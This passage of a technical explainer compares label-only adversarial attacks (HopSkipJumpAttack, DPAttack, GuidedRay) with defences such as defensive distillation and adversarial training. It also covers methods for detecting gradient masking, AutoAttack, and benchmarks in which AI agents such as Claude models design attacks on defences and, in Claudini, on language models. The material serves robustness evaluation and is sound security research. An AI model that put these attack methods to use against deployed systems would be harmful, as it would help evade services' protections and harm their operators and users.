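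The direction estimates use most of the queries. With the default precision, a binary search on MNIST takes about 15 queries. The first direction estimate takes 100, and later estimates take more, in proportion to the square root of the round number. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers about five rounds, and 50,000 covers about eighty.

The next table gives the median L2 distance of untargeted attacks on undefended networks.

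| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

On MNIST, the two attacks achieve nearly the same final results, but HopSkipJumpAttack gets close to its final result with a quarter of the queries.

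### HopSkipJumpAttack on defended networks

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of defended MNIST network. The distilled network came from Carlini and Wagner's code.

| Defence | Success with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 | Success within an L2 distance of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 86% at 1,000 queries, 99% at 50,000 | 91% at 2,000 queries |
| Region-based classification | 82% at 2,000 queries | 93% at 2,000 queries |
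| Adversarial training | 11% at 50,000 queries | Not reported |

These attacks appear to be untargeted, because the paper converts one of the success rates into the network's accuracy on altered images. The limits are generous, since a change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average change of only 0.18 to reach random targets on a distilled MNIST network.

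HopSkipJumpAttack, with 10,000 to 50,000 queries, did about as well on the distilled network as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack under both distance measures, so the white-box attacker's advantage was mainly speed. Chen and colleagues also found that distillation did not greatly change how many queries HopSkipJumpAttack needed. Both results fit the argument based on the order of the logits.

HopSkipJumpAttack also compares well with BANA, which uses a distilled model's probabilities. BANA needed about 20,000 queries for each untargeted example on distilled MNIST networks, and its average L2 distances were about 3 to 4. HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3.0 for 91% of images, using only labels and a tenth of the queries. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but the result makes sense because BANA uses many of its queries far from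 the boundary, where a saturated output gives little information beyond the label, while HopSkipJumpAttack reaches the boundary with its first binary search.

Adversarial training provided real robustness against the same attack. With the same limit of 0.3 on pixel changes and the same 50,000 queries, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the distilled network but only 11% of the time on one trained to resist adversarial examples. A white-box attack using repeated gradient sign steps succeeded only 7.4% of the time on this second network, so the low success rate was not due to a lack of gradients. The limit of 0.3 favours this network, because its designers proposed it for measuring robustness, but the 88-percentage-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

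Chen and colleagues also attacked a classifier that has no gradients. It turns each pixel black or white according to a threshold, then classifies the result with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, it took 3,000 queries to reach that distance on half of the images and 25,000 to reach it on 99%. The higher threshold made the classifier more robust because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so the attacker must change them a lot to cross it. The Boundary Attack did much worse here, with a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

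### Region-based classification and random answers

The second row of the table lists region-based classification, a defence introduced in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017). Cao and Gong took adversarial examples made with the Carlini–Wagner attack and classified 10,000 random points in a small hypercube around each one. Most of the points still had the original input's label. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just across the decision boundary, so most of the region around the adversarial example is on the correct side.

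The defence leaves the trained network unchanged and takes a majority vote of its predictions at random points in such a hypercube. A larger hypercube resists larger adversarial changes but may cause the defence to misclassify ordinary images. The defender therefore picks the largest size that does not lower accuracy on a separate set of unaltered images.

In Cao's tests, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on distilled networks. When an attacker who knew about the defence doubled the noise to move each example further past the boundary, the highest success rate on MNIST rose to 64%.

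HopSkipJumpAttack reached 82% and 93% with 2,000 queries, though under different distance limits and without a target class. The Carlini–Wagner attack looked for the boundary of the underlying network, and the majority vote then overturned many of its results. HopSkipJumpAttack queried the complete defence, so it looked for the boundary of the majority vote. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for randomised defences.

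Because the points are random, the vote can go either way near the boundary, and the same image can receive different labels. One wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half. Chen and colleagues had to make the search less precise to keep the attack stable, and the attack converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks.

Random labels are a more serious problem for HopSkipJumpAttack when they occur everywhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly replaced a share of the labels returned by an MNIST classifier and measured how far the attack's final image was from the original.

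| Share of labels replaced | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack with each query sent three times | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Replacing one label in twenty nearly quadrupled the distance. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer helped, but it used over twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, an adaptation of HopSkipJumpAttack. PopSkipJump estimates how random the answers are near the boundary and sends only as many extra queries as it needs. It did as well against several randomised defences as HopSkipJumpAttack did on the same networks without them, so the randomness added almost no robustness.

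A distilled model always gives the same label for the same image, so the original HopSkipJumpAttack works on it without changes to handle randomness.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. Many of them search over directions from the original image instead of over images. A binary search can measure the distance to the decision boundary in any given direction, and the attack looks for the direction in which that distance is shortest.

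*RayS*, an attack from 2020, limits the largest change to any pixel. It moves every pixel by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attack flips the signs of a block of pixels, keeps the change if the boundary is closer in the new direction, and moves on to smaller blocks. Two attacks from 2026 build on this by choosing better starting directions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the region-based attack, present the first, DPAttack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It starts from a pattern based on the coarse and fine detail in the image, then flips connected patches of the pattern instead of arbitrary blocks. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) present the second, a targeted attack, in *GuidedRay*. It takes an image of the target class, makes varied copies by rotating, cropping or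 recolouring it, and uses one query per copy to check whether that copy's direction leads to the target class.

The table compares both attacks with HopSkipJumpAttack, as their developers measured it.

| Test | Largest pixel change | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ImageNet | 0.05 | 100 | 15.0% | 66.0% (DPAttack) |
| Untargeted, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20.5% | 97.5% (DPAttack) |
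| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 31.3% (GuidedRay) |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 5,000 | 51.8% | 81.0% (GuidedRay) |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 0.2 | 5,000 | 35.5% | 40.2% (GuidedRay) |

The DPAttack comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 21% of ImageNet images even with 5,000 queries. The original HopSkipJumpAttack paper reports a median change of 0.017 on a network of the same type with the same number of queries, so the attack must have succeeded on at least half of the images within a limit of 0.05. The two teams may have used different settings or versions of the attack. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to reconcile, because the original paper's median change of 0.028 for targeted attacks at 5,000 queries fits a success rate of about 52% at a limit of 0.03.

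DPAttack changed the label on four commercial image-labelling services in 75% to 100% of attempts, using about 20 queries on average and changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

Targeted attacks remain much harder. GuidedRay needed 5,000 queries to reach 40% on ImageNet, even with a limit four times as large as DPAttack's. It did better when it started from more images of the target class, reaching 77.4% with 30.

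Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, running 13 earlier attacks and several versions of their own on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their basic attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to the search, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models to suggest directions, which it then tests on the target. The table gives the average L2 distance for untargeted attacks on one undefended network.

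| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| ARS-OPT, searching a smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT with two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 |

A distance of 44.53, spread evenly over one of these images, changes each value by about 22 grey levels, and a distance of 9.91 changes each by about 5. The substitutes help most when queries are scarce. By 10,000 queries, the attack performs almost as well without them.

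None of these three studies includes defensive distillation in its main experiments. The defended networks they test mostly use forms of adversarial training, which researchers now treat as a more serious obstacle than distillation. Adversarial training still hinders these attacks. GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 5.7% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and DPAttack reached about 50% at 1,000 queries on an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

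We can therefore only predict how distillation affects the newer attacks. They use only labels, so saturation can't affect them, and they should work nearly as well on distilled networks as on undefended ones. The somewhat larger distances on distilled CIFAR-10 networks could lower their success rates when the permitted change is very small.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service cannot stop returning labels, but it can restrict how many it returns, most simply with a rate limit. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. The next table shows how long each attack would take at that rate.

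| Attack on one image | Queries | Time at 1,800 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, run until it converges | 1,200,000 | 11 hours |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, large budget | 50,000 | 28 minutes |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, small budget | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| DPAttack on commercial services | about 20 | under a second |

A query limit like this slowed the first label-only attacks, and it would still hinder an attacker who wanted to alter thousands of images. It does almost nothing to stop an attack that needs 20 queries. A limit strict enough to stop such an attack would also block ordinary customers.

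Services can also monitor for the many near-copies of one image that a label-only attack sends, since customers usually send different photographs. Liu and colleagues report that one such monitor detected nearly every run of the older attacks, usually within about a dozen queries, but missed a new variant of their own attack.

A third option is to give less information near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks make most of their queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could restrict queries there or answer "unknown" when the model's confidence is low. The second idea resembles the outlier class in Papernot and McDaniel's extended defence. It would be awkward to apply to a distilled model, whose confidence is close to 100% for almost every image. The service would have to measure confidence differently, for example by dividing the logits by the training temperature before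 computing probabilities.

These measures all make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove any of them. The measures also do little against transfer attacks, which search for adversarial examples on another network.

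## How to test whether a defence only hides its gradients

If a label-only attack succeeds easily where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was a poor test of the defence. Label-only attacks are a useful check, but they are slow, and an evaluator with full access to the network can run stronger tests. By 2018, so many defences had failed in similar ways that researchers could list the usual symptoms.

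### Five warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. Defensive distillation was not among the nine, but the paper's list of warning signs applies to any defence:

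- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack.
- **An attack with no distortion limit succeeds less than 100% of the time.** Without a limit, the attacker could turn the image into any other image.
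- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** The evaluator tries 100,000 or more random points in the ε-neighbourhood.
- **Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate.** A larger limit gives the attacker more images to choose from.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, shows how a sign of hidden gradients can lead to a better attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. The encoding's inventors designed a white-box attack for it, and a CIFAR-10 network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under that attack at ε = 0.031. The sign was that a black-box attack, which used adversarial examples made on a different network, cut accuracy further, to 67%.

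Athalye and colleagues then ran the network forwards as usual, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This cut the accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

The next table compares the five signs with the results on distilled networks.

| Warning sign | Seen with defensive distillation? |
|---|---|
| One-step beats iterative | No. Untargeted gradient sign attacks failed in both forms |
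| Black-box beats white-box | Yes. Attacks through a substitute succeeded where direct ones failed |
| No limit, but less than 100% success | Yes. L-BFGS has no distortion limit and made no progress |
| Random sampling beats gradients | Probably not |
| Larger limit, same success | Expected wherever the computed gradient is exactly zero |

The clearest sign that a defence only hides its gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. With no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.3, the fast gradient sign method fooled one distilled MNIST network less than 1.5% of the time, while HopSkipJumpAttack, which used only the predicted labels, fooled another 99% of the time.

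The last sign appears because the fast gradient sign method doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε. A plot of attack success against ε would have been nearly flat, revealing the problem without any new attack.

Comparing one-step and iterative attacks does not help here, because a zero gradient stops both. Random sampling is also a weak test, because it could miss the adversarial examples of a network with no defence at all. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, a gradient step of 0.1 per pixel raised the score by 7.84. Random steps of the same size change it by about 0.28 on average, and the best of 100,000 random tries would raise it by only about 1.2.

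### A defence with none of the signs

The five signs are evidence of masking, but showing none of them is no reason to think a defence is robust. Although Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, other researchers began to treat it as a checklist and to claim real robustness for any defence without the signs.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside the network, usually to its weights, and learns during training how strong the noise should be. The defence had passed all five checks. Popovic's team tested it on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, in networks that also had adversarial training, with changes of up to 4/255:

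| Network | Accuracy under an ordinary iterative attack | Accuracy when the attack averages 25 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under the ordinary attack, the noise seemed to raise accuracy by almost ten percentage points. But each gradient depended on one random draw of the noise, so it was unreliable. When the attack averaged the gradients from 25 draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise.

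The region-based attack on distilled networks also averages gradients over noise, but the attacker supplies the noise. A distilled network is deterministic, so the usual form of expectation over transformation would not help against it. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but note that even the longer list may miss some cases.

### Rescaling the logits

A more direct test for a saturated softmax is to rescale the logits and rerun the attack. Rescaling changes no labels, so it should not change the attack's success rate either. If it does, the attack depended on the scale of the logits.

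In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested logit rescaling on another team's defended CIFAR-10 network, whose softmax was already saturated. They attacked it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and this change alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

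Their full results for the same network show how much depends on the loss:

| Attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| Projected gradient descent, cross-entropy | 78.94% |
| Projected gradient descent, logit difference | 40.21% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks | 40.22% |

The figures for projected gradient descent are the best of six versions, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, all six left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. Getting the same result at every step size is itself a warning sign, because the attack is probably not changing most of the images at all.

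The network's inventors reported an accuracy of 43.17% under attack, which is close to the true figure. But a later evaluator who runs only the standard attack could conclude that the network is almost twice as robust as it is.

Carlini and Wagner's repaired saliency map attack had already used the same kind of rescaling against defensive distillation. A jump in an attack's success rate after rescaling shows that the defence was hiding its gradients. The lack of a jump is inconclusive, because the fast gradient sign method still failed on a distilled network after Carlini and Wagner rescaled its logits.

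### A loss that ignores scale

Instead of looking for the right divisor, Croce and Hein built one into the loss. Let y be the correct class, and let Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and Z₍₃₎ be the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits. Their difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The attacker tries to make this number as large as possible. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once the label is wrong.

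If the logits are 300, 120 and 40, and the first class is correct, the ratio is −(300 − 120)/(300 − 40), or about −0.69. Dividing the logits by 100 gives 3, 1.2 and 0.4, and the ratio is still −0.69. Because this rescaling doesn't change the loss at any image, it doesn't change the gradient either, so large logits can no longer shrink the gradient toward zero. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged.

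The logit difference that Carlini and Wagner used lacks this property, because its gradient scales with the logits. This rarely matters in practice, but an extreme enough scale could cause numerical problems for this loss too. When Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 defended networks, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than the new loss and never more than 5 points better. On the saturated network described above, the logit difference did better, leaving 40.21% accuracy compared with 44.45% for the new loss.

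The new loss needs at least three classes, so it could not have been used on Katzir and Elovici's two-digit network. It also has to receive the logits. If the evaluator's software instead passes it a distilled network's saturated probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, the loss is exactly −1 and stays there when the image changes slightly.

### AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to testing defences gave researchers good advice, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow it could get their evaluations wrong. They wanted a test that needs no tuning, and combined four attacks into one package, AutoAttack:

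1. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size.
2. The same method on a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve its score, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

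The automatic step size starts at twice ε. At fixed checkpoints, if too few recent steps have increased the loss, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. They did not test defensive distillation, but two of the four attacks use the logits without a softmax, so they will probably succeed on a distilled network.

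They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### What a query-based attack adds

Square Attack is in the package because the other three attacks all use gradients, and a defence can spoil the gradients of every loss at once. The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks after attack in Croce and Hein's tests. Each pixel could change by up to about 8 grey levels, or about 5 for ensemble diversity.

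| Defence | No attack | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Ensemble diversity | 93.44% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump as the image changes, which disrupts gradients of any kind. FAB, a gradient-based attack, did not fool the network on any additional images. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced the accuracy to 20.44%, although the defence's inventors had reported 52.4%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even the combined figure of 18.50% overstated the defence's robustness.

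Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, withstood a black-box attack much better than it withstood gradient attacks. Square Attack lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points after 5,000 queries, so an evaluator who used only that attack might have called the defence a success. Three standard gradient attacks, none of them adapted to this defence, each reduced accuracy to 0.18% or less.

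A successful black-box attack proves that a network is vulnerable, because anyone can check the adversarial examples it found, but an attack that fails may just have run out of queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a few thousand random changes explore very little of that space, whereas one gradient gives the slope for every value at once.

Saturation in a distilled network also hinders query-based attacks that use the output probabilities. A query-based attack is therefore an independent check on distillation only if it uses the labels or the logits. An evaluator who owns the network can supply either.

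No fixed set of attacks can settle whether a defence only hides its gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. They therefore ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. Dividing the logits by T, which took one line of algebra, was an adaptive attack in this sense.

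### Later uses of defensive distillation

After 2015, researchers applied the defence to other kinds of data. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tried it on a classifier of Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). Soll, Hinz and colleagues tested it on text in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation for Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). The table compares both papers' results with those of *E-SMAD*.

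| Work | Attack | Could it see past saturation? | Result for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, malware | A version of the saliency map attack that follows the output probabilities | Not reliably | Promising |
| Soll and colleagues, text | Changes to words, including examples transferred between networks | Yes, for the transferred examples | Almost no benefit |
| *E-SMAD* | Projected gradient descent, in one test | Not once the gradients round to zero | Attack success as low as 1.90% at high temperatures |

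Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what saturation would produce. Distillation seemed to work well against attacks that depend on the softmax but poorly against adversarial examples from another network. Neither of the favourable results is strong evidence that distillation had moved the boundaries between classes.

Text and malware classifiers also need different tests from image classifiers. An attacker cannot change a word by 0.01, and a changed app must still work, so the limits on pixel changes have no direct equivalent. Transfer and label-only attacks are easier to adapt because the attacker only has to submit a changed text or app and read the label.

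Recent surveys still list defensive distillation as a defence. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (Sen, 2026) groups it with adversarial training, input preprocessing and gradient masking. It reports that these methods have had partial success against certain attacks, but that some need a lot of computation and others fail against adaptive attackers. "Partial success" is generous to distillation, since a small change could make the attacks it stopped work again. Listing gradient masking as a defence technique is even stranger, because researchers introduced the term to describe a way in which defences fail.

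*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes "defense distillation" in its review of ways to protect systems that learn by trial and error. The argument about labels also applies to such a system if it always takes the highest-scoring action, because the temperature does not change which action scores highest. If the system instead samples actions according to their probabilities, resetting the temperature to 1 would change its behaviour by making it choose the top action almost every time.

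### Adversarial distillation is a different method

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, compare "network distillation" with adversarial training, certified defences and other methods. A label that broad can cover two very different techniques. In adversarial distillation, the student network learns from adversarial examples, from a teacher that is already robust, or from both. A typical version trains the student to minimise

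average over x of D(F_student(x + δ), F_teacher(x))

Here D measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and δ is a change within the ε-neighbourhood, computed by an attack on the student to do the most damage. The student has to give the altered image roughly the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

Defensive distillation trains both of its networks only on ordinary images, with no perturbation δ, so the student isn't penalised for mislabelling an altered image. Adversarial distillation is closer to adversarial training, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct labels. Unlike defensive distillation, it doesn't depend on changing the temperature at deployment.

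Adversarial distillation should also behave differently from the 2015 defence when tested. If it works, it moves the boundaries between classes, so label-only and transfer attacks should also succeed less often. Adversarial training had this effect on MNIST, where white-box and label-only attacks both did badly. A paper that reports good results for "distillation" therefore can't be compared with the 2015 defence unless it specifies which images the student trained on.

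### Letting AI agents run the attacks

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and most published defences are never tested with one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could design these attacks. The benchmark contains 51 working public implementations from 46 papers and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than 0.3 for MNIST or 8/255 for colour photographs. It breaks a defence if it cuts the accuracy to less than half its original value.

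The agent works in four steps, as a human expert might. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the March 2025 version of the study, and the next table shows the number of the 51 real defences on which it completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Make the network accept an image and return probabilities | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Use one gradient sign step to check that the gradient is useful | 13 |
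| Extend this to an iterative attack | 11 |

Most of the failures came from awkward code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. But masked gradients also stopped the agents. When the gradient existed but was no use for the attack, the model never found the right repair. In one case, a model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixels. Giving the agent the paper that described a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

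The first step would cause trouble on a distilled network because it uses probabilities, which are saturated. The agent would have to notice the zeros and go back to the logits. The 2015 distillation paper is among the 46 in the collection, but the published results have no entry under its name, so they don't show whether any agent broke the defence.

Agents improved quickly. In the version that appeared at a conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

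| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was barely better than the older model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences. These models are now well over a year old, so current agents would probably do better.

Even a perfect agent would not reach 100% on this benchmark, because some of its adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their accuracy under the strongest known attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, the accuracy of one such network fell only from 84.92% to 53.08%. As with black-box attacks, an agent's failure does not show that the defence is sound, though anyone can verify a success by running the altered images through the network.

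Such a test is cheap enough to run routinely. In the March study, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Agents have begun to design attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents had a library of existing methods and a script to score new ones. The white-box attacks they developed on language models outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The agents relied heavily on ideas from the library, did much worse without it, and rarely came up with anything fundamentally new.
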